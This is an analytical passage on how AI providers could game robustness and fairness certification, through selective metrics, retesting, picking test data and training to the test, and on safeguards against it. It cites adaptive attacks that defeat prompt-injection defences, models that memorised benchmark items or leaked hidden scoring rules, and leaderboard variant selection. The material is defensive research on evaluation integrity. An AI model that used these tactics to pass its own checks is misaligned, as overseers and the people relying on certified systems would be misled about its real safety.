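The simplest adjustment is to narrow the set of perturbations. Without the older scanner, the classifier's lowest result rises from 85% to 92%. If the rule uses an average, the company can also raise its score by adding tests. Two mild changes on which the classifier scores 94% would lift the average from 90% to 91.6%, and the report would look more thorough. The choice of perturbations can have a much larger effect when the tests are attacks. Tramèr and Boneh's classifier fell from 71.0% to 8.7% once the attacker could also choose to rotate the image.

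Shrinking the perturbation budget is harder to notice because the list of tests stays the same. The company can measure accuracy at ten strengths of blur, find the strongest one at which the classifier still passes, and call it "typical clinical blur". It can choose an attack budget in the same way. The image network whose robust accuracy fell from 46.95% to 22.29% when the budget doubled would pass a 40% threshold at the smaller budget and fail it at the larger one.

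The company can also keep the same perturbations and budget but search less hard for failures. The classic examples come from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), which re-examined nine defences for image classifiers that a major machine-learning conference had accepted. Most strong attacks, such as projected gradient descent, move step by step towards an error. Seven of the nine defences made the direction of these steps misleading or impossible to calculate, for instance by altering each image at random before classifying it. The attacks then got stuck, although damaging perturbations still existed.

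Athalye and colleagues built attacks that got round this problem and stayed within the budgets that the defences' own developers had stated. Accuracy fell to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven defences and to 55% for the seventh. These figures are for the defences alone, without the training on attacked images that some of the developers had also proposed.

Athalye and colleagues point out that a defence can block attacks in this way without its developers intending it, so the results are not evidence of dishonesty. But a provider that knows its product does this could run a standard attack and truthfully report that the attack failed. An assessor can look for the five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues described, such as random guessing that finds errors a more sophisticated attack misses. Other researchers began to treat these signs as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues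 (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs don't cover every case, so a clean result isn't conclusive.

Language models have the same problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two defences that change how the prompt presents untrusted text to the model. The attack success rate was as low as 1% with a benchmark's fixed attacks, but above 95% for both defences with a search that adapted to the defence.

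The tester also decides how long a test runs. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker had 500 rounds to make models reveal protected information. The strongest defences that relied on the model's own behaviour held for 247 to 277 rounds and then failed almost completely. A provider that stopped after 200 rounds could have reported that these defences held. A filter on the model's outputs leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, so some defences can pass a long test.

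### Groups, test data and thresholds

The company can hide the worst group's result by averaging, without changing the tests. The classifier with an overall accuracy of 91.6%, for example, scored 70% at one of three hospitals. The company can also redraw the groups, perhaps by merging that hospital with a larger one.

In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) measured how much such choices can change a fairness score. They built 61,440 versions of a model that uses US census data to predict who has public health insurance, and evaluated each in 28 ways without changing its predictions. Some evaluations compared every racial group with every other, and some compared white people with everyone else combined. Others left out small groups or used only part of the data, such as people in Los Angeles or US citizens.

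The score was the largest difference in error rates between groups, from 0 (no difference) to 1. For 94.51% of the models, the highest and lowest of the 28 scores were at least 0.9 apart. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 when the researchers used all the data and kept the groups separate, but 0 under a different evaluation.

Some of this spread probably comes from tiny groups. The smallest made up about 0.01% of the training data, and a group with a handful of people can have an error rate of 0% or 100% by chance. A company could therefore give a respectable statistical reason for merging or dropping small groups, even if it did so to hide a failure.

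Testing many groups can also hide a failure. Meding and Hagendorff trained a program on a US medical survey to predict how much health care people use. Its error rates for two racial groups differed by 6.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.1. A tester could also group people by any of the 134 yes-or-no attributes in the data. Someone who tests all 134 will find some differences by chance, so statisticians recommend wider intervals when there are many comparisons. After this correction, the interval ran from −0.4 to 13.1, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

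A company could exploit this correction by padding the list with irrelevant attributes. It could do the same for robustness by testing the classifier under 134 changes, most of them harmless, and reporting that none caused a statistically significant loss of accuracy.

Choosing the test data gives a company even more freedom. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, trained four kinds of model on Boston mortgage data, using ten random divisions of the data into training and test sets. They measured the gap between men and women in the share of favourable predictions. The simplest model, logistic regression, was by far the least fair on average, with a gap of 20.1 percentage points, compared with 9.0 to 10.6 for the others. On one division, however, its gap was 6.7 points, the smallest of the four. A company that reported only this division would give a correct but misleading figure.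 Black and colleagues warn that a careless developer who tries only one division could do the same by accident.

The company could instead pick individual cases. In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025) studied a company that gives an auditor a sample of its data, which a public authority can compare with the full dataset. They measured fairness by dividing the share of favourable decisions in the worse-treated group by the share in the better-treated one. A common rule requires this ratio to be at least 0.8. They looked for samples with a high ratio that seven statistical tests, run separately, could not distinguish from a random draw.

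| Dataset | True ratio | Best undetected ratio, 10% sample | Best undetected ratio, 20% sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income above $50,000 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Income, newer census data | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | None above the true ratio |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
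| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

In three of the seven datasets, a model that breaks the rule could appear to meet it. In two, the true ratio was already fairly close to 0.8. In the third, only about 1% of cases were positive, so a few changes were enough. Some of the methods fabricated data by altering people's records, but methods that only chose which real people to include came within 0.01 of the best result every time.

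Larger samples left less room for manipulation. The calculation assumes that the company knows which tests the authority will use, which gives the company an advantage. It also assumes that the authority has access to the full dataset. An assessor who receives only the sample can't run these comparisons.

Choosing the threshold after seeing the result requires no statistics. The company with the 85% result can adopt a threshold of 84% and leave 88% out of its report. A relative threshold, such as "no worse than radiologists", is just as flexible because the company can decide which radiologists to compare with.

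A threshold known in advance has a different weakness, because developers can aim for it. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths” Rule*, write that the US rule of thumb behind the 0.8 ratio was originally used to check, after the fact, whether a hiring practice had put a group at a disadvantage. They warn that using such a test as a target while building a model raises new concerns about gaming. For example, a developer could tune the X-ray classifier to score exactly 88% under the three listed changes while making it worse under a fourth.

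### Retesting until a pass

Even with a fixed metric and threshold, a company can pass by luck if it tests repeatedly. Suppose the classifier's true accuracy on the older scanner is 85% and each test uses 200 new X-rays. It will score 88% or higher by chance in about 14% of tests. If the company can retest and report only a passing result, it has about a 77% chance of passing within ten attempts. With 2,000 X-rays per test, the classifier would pass by chance only about once in 10,000 tests, so retesting helps a company most when the tests are small.

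The company can also submit several slightly different versions of its system and keep the best one. AI companies have done this on Chatbot Arena, a website that scores models by having people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbot replies. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies tested many unreleased variants there without having to publish all the scores. Meta had 27 variants on the site shortly before it released Llama 4.

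To measure the benefit, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The lead researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

Arena, the organisation that runs the website, replied that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference between their scores was noise. That is correct, but a company that publishes only its best score benefits from this noise.

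The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report in one place that testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points in a simulation, but in another they give about 50 points for 20 variants. Arena objected that they had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says this shrinks towards zero as new votes come in.

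Arena also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that every provider could use it, and that helping companies find their best model is good. If a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, Arena planned to label its scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, found an earlier reply from Arena disappointing. He thought it did not address the main problem, which is that companies can test dozens of models and publish only the best score.

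Arena's argument about new votes works well for a leaderboard, where a lucky score will fall as new votes come in. It doesn't help much with certification, which usually rests on tests done before the sale, so a lucky pass stands until someone tests the system again.

### The chance of passing at least one metric

A company that can choose among metrics gets several chances to pass in much the same way. An earlier example gave a weak product a 20% chance of passing each of ten independent tests. With five independent metrics, the chance that a substandard system passes at least one is

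$$1-(1-0.2)^5=1-0.8^5\approx0.67$$

The result depends heavily on whether the metrics are independent, meaning that passing one does not change a system's chance of passing another.

| Relation between the five metrics | Chance of passing at least one |
| --- | --- |
| They always agree | 20% |
| They all agree for half of the systems and are independent for the rest | 44% |
| They are independent | 67% |
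| No system ever passes two of them | 100% |

Free choice does no harm if the metrics always agree. The last row is an extreme case, but metrics can conflict when a system has to give up one kind of robustness to gain another, and free choice can then do more harm than it would if the metrics were independent.

Buyers care more about the share of certified systems that are substandard. Suppose 50 sound and 50 substandard systems apply, and each sound system has a 90% chance of passing any one metric, while each substandard system has a 20% chance. With a single compulsory metric, 45 sound and 10 substandard systems pass on average, so 18% of the certified systems are substandard. With a free choice among five independent metrics, nearly all 50 sound systems pass, but so do about 34 substandard ones, which raises the share to 40%. Free choice also certifies five sound systems that the compulsory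 metric would have rejected, which is the legitimate argument for tailoring.

Real robustness metrics fall between these cases. Taori and colleagues found that ordinary image classifiers' accuracy on old photographs predicted their accuracy on new ones almost perfectly, so a company would gain little by choosing between those two tests. Tramèr and Boneh found large conflicts between robustness to different kinds of attack, so a company could gain a lot by choosing which attack to test against.

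Fairness metrics can differ even on which group is at a disadvantage. When Meding and Hagendorff applied 12 metrics to their health-care program, four indicated a bias against white people and eight a bias against black people. These counts reflect only the direction of each difference, and some of the differences may be too small to matter. A company accused of bias against black people could still appear to refute the accusation by choosing one of the four metrics that indicated the opposite.

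### From analogies to certificates

None of this evidence documents an AI system gaining certification through a favourable robustness metric. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so there has been little opportunity for such a case under that law. The lack of an example is therefore weak evidence that such selection won't happen.

The evidence is strongest that selection is technically possible. The failed defences are directly about robustness, and they misled skilled researchers who had no obvious wish to deceive anyone. A company that wanted a weak test could have got the same high scores at least as easily. The fairness studies also show that a favourable result can survive a careful check, but they use a different kind of metric, and most of them show what a dishonest company could do rather than what companies do.

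The Chatbot Arena evidence comes closest to actual commercial behaviour. It shows that companies test many variants when the rules allow it and a good ranking is valuable. However, these companies chose among models scored on a fixed metric, rather than among metrics for a fixed model. A leaderboard also has no assessor who can reject a result.

Lafargue and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which cheated in official emissions tests by building cars that detected the test and met the limits only while it lasted. The company didn't need to choose the metric to cheat, so a compulsory metric doesn't prevent every kind of cheating.

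These examples justify treating the loophole as a realistic risk when designing certification rules, but not accusing any particular certified company of exploiting it. They also can't be used to estimate how often providers would choose robustness metrics selectively, or how many unsafe systems would pass as a result.

### Do existing rules already deter it?

A provider could reply that it has good reason to choose its metrics honestly. If its classifier harms patients, it may have to pay damages, market surveillance authorities can order corrections, and hospitals will stop buying. The AI Act also requires the provider to define its metrics before testing and explain in its technical documentation why they are appropriate. A provider that sells to hospitals with older scanners would struggle to justify leaving those scanners out of its tests.

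A false test result is easy to condemn once someone finds it, and penalties can be severe. Choosing a metric because it gives a favorable result is harder to punish, because every statement in the report can be true.

In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) examine a similar problem, in which a company trains many models that are about equally accurate and keeps the one whose predictions suit its interests. For each of four datasets, they trained more than 2,000 candidates and kept those whose error score was within 1% of an honestly chosen model's. For 12.8% of applicants in one set of credit applications, and 48.5% in a smaller set from a German bank, at least one of the remaining models reversed the decision. A lender in a dispute with one customer could therefore often find an equally accurate model that supports its side.

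Chou and colleagues then argue that an auditor could detect the selection only if the company had registered its search plan in advance. Documents that describe the search for a model vaguely don't reveal the selection, and neither do queries to the model. Even the training data and code are not enough, because running the code produces the model that the company kept. Chou and colleagues didn't test this argument on real audits, but it applies equally well to metrics. An assessor who repeats the test in the company's report will get the same 92% and find no record of the discarded result on the older scanner.

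Chou and colleagues also reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards in fields such as credit scoring, hiring and DNA evidence. All the fields required some documentation, but none required companies to register their analysis in advance. They conclude that current norms deter fabrication but would not catch selection if the company describes it vaguely enough. They used a language model to search for documents and checked the results by hand, so they may have missed some.

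The AI Act's article on testing goes further than ordinary documentation by ruling out picking the metric after the final test. But it doesn't require the provider to give the metric to an outsider before testing, so an authority checking two years later may have only the provider's own records to show when the provider chose it. A provider could also run informal trials first, then define "beforehand" a metric it already knows its system will pass.

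Liability deters a company from choosing a misleading metric only if someone might discover the problem. Suppose a certificate brings the company €5 million in profit, and the company would lose €20 million if a court or authority later found its metric misleading. On money alone, choosing that metric is profitable if the chance of discovery is below 25%. The company's internal records could raise that chance, since a list of failed and discarded tests would be damaging evidence in court. An honest company therefore has a reason to choose carefully, but a dishonest one may avoid keeping the list.

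The chance of discovery varies a lot between products. A bank whose fraud filter fails will see the losses in its own accounts, probably within weeks, and can compare them with what the provider promised. A missed pneumonia looks like an ordinary mistake, and the patient may end up in a different hospital, where nobody knows that a classifier read the first X-ray. But a notified body has to assess the X-ray classifier and can demand the missing test before the sale. The credit-scoring company assesses itself, and an applicant whom its model wrongly refuses can't easily find out that the model would have failed a harder test.

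## Safeguards that do not require one metric for all

A certification scheme can limit how far providers choose metrics that favor their systems, without requiring them all to use the same one. It can control when a provider commits to a metric, what the provider must report, who picks the tests and who holds the test data.

### Fixing the plan before the test

The AI Act already requires providers to define their metrics and thresholds before testing, but not to show them to an outsider at that point. Preregistration, common in other sciences, adds this step. Researchers deposit their plan in a public registry or with a third party before they see any results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities in AI models, asks developers to state whether they preregistered and which results would have changed their conclusion. The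 maker of the X-ray classifier could write that it will drop its claim if the classifier finds fewer than 90% of pneumonias on any of three listed scanners.

A plan is only useful if it is specific. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a format for reporting AI evaluations, covers whether the plan set the criteria for including and excluding tasks in advance. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) adds the sampling strategy and the failure rate that the test should be able to detect. The failure rate matters because a small test can easily miss rare failures.

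A company can keep its plan private and still prove that it wrote the plan before the test. Before testing, it calculates a hash of the file, a short code that changes if even one character does, and gives the code to the assessor. After the test it hands over the plan, and the assessor checks that the code still matches. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) froze its plan this way on 3 October 2026 and kept a dated log of every later change. The plan also disclosed that three training runs took place before the freeze, so readers can judge what the researchers already knew.

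Preregistration prevents the company from quietly dropping the older scanner after the 85% result, lowering the threshold to 84% or redrawing the groups. It can still replace a faulty test, but anyone reading the log will see when and why.

A registered plan that specifies only "realistic blur" leaves the strength of the blur open. A company could also register several plans and show the assessor only the one that worked, so the registry has to list every plan for a product. The company may also know from earlier trials which tests its classifier will pass. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) reduced this last problem by registering its protocol on 25 March 2026 and then applying it to six language models that came out later, so nobody could have picked the settings to suit those models' results.

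A certification scheme could similarly require X-rays taken after the registration date. But the company would still know that its classifier does badly on older scanners and could leave them out of the plan, so an assessor needs to read the plan before the tests and ask what is missing. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that researchers generally recommend preregistration but that it can cause stress and make projects longer.

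### A minimum set of metrics for each class

A certification scheme can require a few metrics for every product in a class and let providers add others that suit their product. This makes it harder for providers to leave out a relevant test, use a tiny perturbation budget or hide a failure in an average.

The earlier example with 50 sound and 50 substandard systems shows what such a rule could achieve. A sound system has a 90% chance of passing each of five independent metrics, and a substandard one has a 20% chance.

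| Rule | Sound systems certified | Substandard systems certified | Substandard share of certificates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass any one of the five | 50 | 34 | 40% |
| Pass one compulsory metric | 45 | 10 | 18% |
| Pass two compulsory metrics and any one of the other three | 40 | 1 | 2% |
| Pass all five | 30 | 0 | About 0% |

Requiring all five metrics keeps out nearly every substandard system but also rejects 20 of the 50 sound ones. Requiring two compulsory metrics and one free choice keeps out almost as many substandard systems and rejects half as many sound ones. In practice, the differences would be smaller, because metrics for the same class usually overlap.

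A minimum set can also include a test that makes no sense for a particular product. The provider should then be able to omit that test, but only if it narrows the product's intended use to match. The definition of each product class remains a weakness, because a provider may try to place its product in a class with easier tests.

### Layered standards and a shared repository

Someone has to write these minimum sets and keep them up to date. Tamponi and colleagues propose doing this in layers. At the top, horizontal standards define principles and terms for all AI systems. Below them, standards for domains such as healthcare would identify the risks to robustness at each stage of development.

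Each domain would also have a taxonomy of perturbations, listing the changes a system might encounter by use case, data and model, with their causes and possible remedies. The taxonomy for chest X-rays would presumably include older scanners. A company that left them out of its tests would then have to explain why, whereas today an assessor has to think of them.

The last part is a shared repository of good practice, which the European standards organisations would maintain. It would link tests, metrics and thresholds to the risks they address, describe their limitations, and recommend benchmarks and regulatory sandboxes, which are test environments that national authorities supervise under the AI Act. Providers could propose new methods and report their experience, but their contributions would be for information only until an official update. Tamponi and colleagues want this because a standard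 takes years to revise, while a benchmark can become obsolete within months. They find the OECD's existing catalogue of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI out of date and not designed for particular contexts.

The taxonomy seems the most useful part of the proposal for preventing selective metric choice. The repository could make the problem worse, because a long list of accepted methods gives a provider more to choose from, and providers have a reason to propose tests that their own products pass. It would need to show which tests are compulsory for each class and who proposed each method. Nobody has yet tried the proposal.

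### What practitioners say about standard metrics

The survey by Owotogbe and colleagues covered both standard metrics and adaptation to the domain. The 128 practitioners surveyed used a five-point scale to rate each of 43 audit requirements drawn from 74 studies.

Of these practitioners, 82.8% agreed that audits should use standardised robustness metrics, and 85.9% that they should adapt to the domain. At least 68% must have agreed with both, so most saw no contradiction between them. Of the 43 requirements, the one for standard metrics also met the most disagreement, at 10.9%. In their comments, participants supported common metrics, terms and reporting rules but warned against requiring identical tools or methods everywhere.

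Owotogbe and colleagues advise standards and certification bodies to standardise how providers support a robustness claim, instead of mandating one test, metric or threshold. The common rules would cover how to define the claim, the minimum evidence, the auditor's competence and access, reporting, reassessment and how to handle problems found in the audit. Methods and thresholds could differ between domains, but providers would have to justify their choices and any deviations.

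The sample is a weak basis for conclusions about auditors. The researchers invited 1,720 people from GitHub and LinkedIn, and 143 replied. Of the 128 whose answers they used, 57% were between 18 and 24 years old. About 40% had less than a year of experience in assessing or auditing robustness, and another 41% had one to three years. Only a third said they had taken part in robustness audits or assessments.

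The questions were also easy to agree with, because participants could support both standard metrics and adaptation without saying which should take priority when they conflict, or who should pay. The survey suggests that many people in the field would accept the advice, but it can't show that following the advice would stop selective metric choice.

### Reporting every run

A provider that has to report every test it ran can't hide the 85% result on the older scanner, retest until it passes, or submit many versions and show only the best. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of software that generates personalised content, followed such a rule. It fixed the data, scoring rules and stopping criteria, limited how often the system could be changed, and kept all failed attempts. Once the final test data had been seen, it could not serve as fresh evidence for a later version. Under the same rule, a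 classifier that failed on 1,000 X-rays and was then updated would have to be tested on 1,000 new ones.

The company could still run tests on its own computers and leave them out of the log. A scheme can prevent this for official tests by running them on an outside server that records every attempt, but the server would not record early trials run elsewhere. A legal duty to keep a log would still help, because missing records would then be a violation.

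A complete report can also be so long that readers miss a failure in it. The report should therefore present the tests from the registered plan first and list every failed one on the first page.

### Correcting for repeated chances

If a provider gets several chances to pass, the pass mark should be higher than for a single attempt. Suppose a classifier whose true accuracy is only 85% should pass less than 5% of the time. With 200 X-rays and one attempt, the pass mark has to be 179 correct labels, or 89.5%. If the provider may try ten times, the Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% by ten, so each attempt may have a false pass rate of only 0.5%. This raises the pass mark to 183, or 91.5%.

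The correction works only if the assessor knows the number of attempts, so it depends on complete reporting. It also makes good systems less likely to pass unless the tester uses more X-rays.

The correction is easy to apply in the wrong direction. If the provider has to pass every test, extra tests don't raise its chance of passing by luck, so no correction is necessary. And if a test is meant to find failures, a correction makes them harder to find. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes automated checks for the AI Act, including a test of whether a chatbot's advice changes with the user's age, income, origin or gender. This test measures eight features of each answer, such as how cautious it is, and the chatbot passes if none of them shows a statistically significant difference.

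They use the Holm correction, a refinement of Bonferroni that starts with the strongest result. With eight features and the usual 5% level, the strongest difference counts only if its p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance) is below 0.05/8, or about 0.006. A provider could make the test easier to pass by padding the list of features, as with the 134 attributes in the health-care example, because 80 features would lower the limit to about 0.0006. A provider could also pass by testing so few questions that no difference reaches significance.

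A better certification rule requires the provider to show, with a stated confidence, that performance stays above the threshold in every required condition. A small test then counts against the provider because its results are more uncertain.

### Metrics chosen by the assessor

The most direct way to stop a provider from picking a flattering metric is to let someone else pick it. The assessor can choose all the tests, or let the provider propose a plan and then add tests to it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* argues that independent evaluation addresses a conflict of interest that better methods alone can't resolve. It also argues that the evaluator should mainly judge whether the test's design is good enough to support the claim.

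This costs more and requires an assessor who understands both the technology and its use. The assessor also needs access to the system, usually including its internal parameters if the tests involve strong attacks. A provider may reasonably complain that it can't prepare for unknown requirements. One compromise is to publish a list of possible tests in advance and draw some at random. If a classifier fails one of ten listed tests and the assessor draws three, the assessor has a 30% chance of finding the failure. Running all ten would find it every time, so random draws make sense mainly when the tests are expensive.

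The main weakness is that providers often choose and pay their assessor. A company could look for one known for easy tests, which would bring back selective metric choice through the choice of assessor. Owotogbe and colleagues therefore want audits to record who selected and funds the auditor, and whether the auditor helped develop the system. A public authority could also assign assessors. For systems that providers assess themselves, such as most credit-scoring models, this safeguard would need a change in the law.

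### A threshold that depends on the provider's claim

Paul and Nandy propose a way to set the acceptance threshold when the law asks only for an "appropriate" level of robustness. If $F$ is a minimum level for the domain, $C$ is the level the provider claimed in its technical documentation, and $t$ is the largest tolerable decline, the threshold is

$$T=\max(F,\;C-t)$$

The checks record all three inputs and their sources, so an assessor can dispute them. Suppose the floor $F$ is 0.80, the tolerance $t$ is 0.05, and a system resists 84% of the attacks in a test.

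| Claimed level | Claim minus tolerance | Threshold | Result at 0.84 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.87 | Fail |
| 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.84 | Pass |
| 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.80 | Pass |

The system and the risk to its users are the same in every row, but the system fails if the provider claimed 0.92 and passes if the provider claimed 0.82. A provider that cares only about certification should therefore claim 0.85 or less, which gives the lowest possible threshold.

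The rule protects a buyer who relied on the claim of 0.92, so it is a reasonable check on honesty but a poor check on whether the system is good enough. Publishing the claim would put some pressure on providers to claim higher scores, because a provider that claims 0.82 may lose customers to one that claims 0.92. That pressure is weak if buyers don't know which metric the claim refers to, and the AI Act doesn't clearly require providers to tell them.

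A higher floor would help more. With a floor of 0.86, the system fails whatever its provider claimed. A provider's claim affects the threshold only if it exceeds the floor plus the tolerance, so providers gain less from understating their claims when the floor is higher.

Paul and Nandy suggest taking the floor from a published benchmark, or from a harmonised standard once one exists. But a level of 0.80 against one set of attacks is little guide to the right level against another. The floor should come from the same test as the result, and someone other than the provider should set it for each class of system. It could reflect the harm that failures cause and what comparable products achieve, and rise as those products improve.

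An outsider should also set the tolerance. If the provider that claimed 0.92 could raise the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.08, the threshold would fall to 0.84 and the system would pass. The number of attacks also matters because it determines how precise the result is. Paul and Nandy used 200 in one of their case studies. If a system scores 0.84 on 200 attacks, its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.78 to 0.89, a range that includes both 0.80 and 0.87. Narrowing the range to 0.02 either way would take about 1,300 attacks.

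### Are fixed metrics gamed too?

A defender of free choice can object that compulsory metrics only change how developers cheat, because developers who know the test will train their systems to pass it. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) reports that public test data often end up in the training data of large models, on purpose or by accident. According to *FictionalQA* (2025), a small number of test questions in the training data can be enough to inflate a score, even when reworded.

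The best recent evidence comes from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which tested four public language models for memorised test questions by giving each model a question and letting it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base sometimes continued with the next questions in the test, in the right order and with the correct answers. It even reproduced a spelling mistake. It wrote out 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a common programming test, compared with 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base.

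The researchers then counted every memorised item as wrong and recalculated the average over 20 benchmarks.

| Model | Original average | Average with memorised items counted as wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first to last. The second column is probably too harsh, because a model might have solved some of those problems without having seen them. It also misses any questions that a model memorised but didn't write out.

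Developers can train for a test without using its questions. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes the suspicion that some developers choose training examples that closely resemble the tasks in a popular programming test. One sign of this is a large drop in score on slightly changed tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated a comparison between 89 programming tasks and versions in which other researchers had changed the requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of the original tasks and 68.0% of the changed ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Part of the drop could also be because the changed tasks are harder.

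Hidden scoring rules can leak as well. One task asked for a harmony in the style of Bach and gave no vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its answer included all four ranges that the hidden test checks. General knowledge of music could explain this answer, but apparent hidden rules also appeared in Kimi K3.1 Pro's output during normal work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. An automated judge made these counts, so they are approximate.

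These tests measure general ability, but a robustness test with public data has the same weakness. The objection therefore holds for fixed test data. It is much weaker against fixed metrics, because a scheme can keep the rule "find at least 90% of pneumonias on each listed scanner" and use new X-rays every time. Letting providers choose freely doesn't solve the problem either, since a provider could choose the test it trained for.

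Training for a test can also be useful. If the company trains its classifier on many X-rays from older scanners, it will probably do better in hospitals that use them. The result is misleading only if the classifier improves only on the test, for example because it memorised the X-rays or learned the quirks of the program that imitates the scanner.

The rule a leaderboard uses to combine results across tasks affects how many of those tasks a model would have to train on to reach first place. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates this number, assuming that training on a task makes the model the best at it. For 4,507 models and 24 tasks, the median was 13 tasks when the leaderboard averaged scores and 22 when it averaged how often a model beat the others.

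This isn't a reason for certification to count wins, because a system doesn't have to come first to be certified. If a system must reach a minimum score on every test, its provider needs to train only for the tests the system would otherwise fail, and there may be only one. But high scores on other tests can't make up for a low score on that one, as they can when scores are averaged.

### Hidden and refreshed test data

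Hidden test data make memorisation much harder. An independent body keeps the data, providers submit their systems to its server, and the server returns a result. Refreshed tests regularly replace their questions or images, so memorising old ones no longer helps. Both methods also limit a provider's ability to pick favourable test data.

The benefit of fresh data is measurable. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which researchers wrote a new version of a popular school mathematics test. Some models scored up to 8% lower on it than on the public version.

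Repeated submissions can gradually undermine the secrecy of a test. If a company can submit 100 versions of its classifier and see each score, it can select the version that happens to suit the hidden X-rays. The server should limit the number of attempts and return only a pass or a fail. If a language model runs only on the provider's computers, the tester has to send the hidden questions there, and the provider could store them. A contract can forbid this, but an outsider would find it hard to check whether the provider had complied.

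Hidden test data, such as the secret prompts in the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, are also harder to criticise. The testing body can give auditors access to the data and publish old data once it has replaced them.

*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) recommends private or continuously refreshed tests but points out that leaderboards need constant maintenance. This maintenance costs money and, for X-rays, requires new patients, permission to use their images and doctors to confirm the diagnoses. A new test set may also be easier or harder than the last, so testers should run a few older systems on both sets to measure the difference.

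### Checks after deployment

Results from real use can expose failures that every earlier test missed, whether the provider chose an easy metric, passed by luck or trained for the test. They also reveal changes in the system. In one of Paul and Nandy's two case studies, a financial advice chatbot used a document collection that its operator rebuilt every week. Over six weeks, the share of its answers that contained invented content rose from 3.2% to 7.1% on the same 500 questions. The model had not changed, so nobody had ordered a new assessment. An automated check found the first rebuild by comparing the collection's hash with the hash from the original assessment.

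Such checks can take little time. Paul and Nandy report that their software found the same eight problems in the chatbot as a manual audit, in 18 hours of work instead of 72. People spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing the failures it had flagged. These figures come from the software's own developers and cover only one chatbot, so the time saved may be smaller elsewhere.

Owotogbe and colleagues recommend reassessment at planned intervals and after important changes, such as a new model version or a newly discovered attack. One of their participants warned against reassessing after every minor change. The certification scheme, rather than the provider, should define which changes are important, because a provider could otherwise call every change minor.

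Monitoring the X-ray classifier can't replace testing it before the sale, because its errors are hard to find. Suppose a clinic sees ten confirmed pneumonias a month and the provider promised that the classifier would find 90% of them. If it finds only 40%, one month of data will usually be enough to notice. If it finds 80%, the clinic will need about 70 confirmed cases, or seven months, for a good chance of detecting the decline. Someone also has to trace the patients whom the classifier wrongly cleared, and some of them will have come to harm by then.

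### Costs and remaining weaknesses

The safeguards differ most in how much access an outsider needs. The costs in the table are rough judgements, since nobody has compared all the safeguards in the same certification scheme.

| Safeguard | Cost | Access needed | Remaining weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan fixed before testing | Low | The dated plan | Provider may already know what it will pass |
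| Minimum set of metrics | Medium, mostly for writing and updating it | Test results | Class may be too broad, or the tests outdated |
| Reporting every run | Low to medium | Complete test log | Provider can leave out private trials |
| Correction for repeated chances | Low, but needs more test data | Number of attempts | Wrong if the log is incomplete, and can hide failures |
| Metrics chosen by the assessor | High | The system, often with its internals | Provider may choose a lenient assessor |
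| Threshold tied to the claim | Low | Claim, floor, tolerance and result | Rewards low claims if the floor is low |
| Hidden or refreshed test data | High | Ability to run the system | Leaks, upkeep and less public scrutiny |
| Checks after deployment | Medium, and continuous | Records from users and confirmed outcomes | Harm comes first, and some errors stay unnoticed |

A registered plan and a complete log take little effort, but each depends on the other. An authority needs the log to see failed attempts and the plan to know which tests the provider meant to count. Even the credit-scoring company, which assesses itself, could realistically adopt both along with a minimum set of metrics. An authority could check the plan's date and the log years later without running the model.

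A notified body already has to assess the X-ray classifier, so an outsider could add tests and use hidden X-rays during that assessment without a new institution. Hospitals that share the cost of collecting those X-rays could use them to assess every competing product. The same effort would be hard to justify for a system whose errors do little harm, and one practitioner in the survey warned against overburdening low-risk systems.
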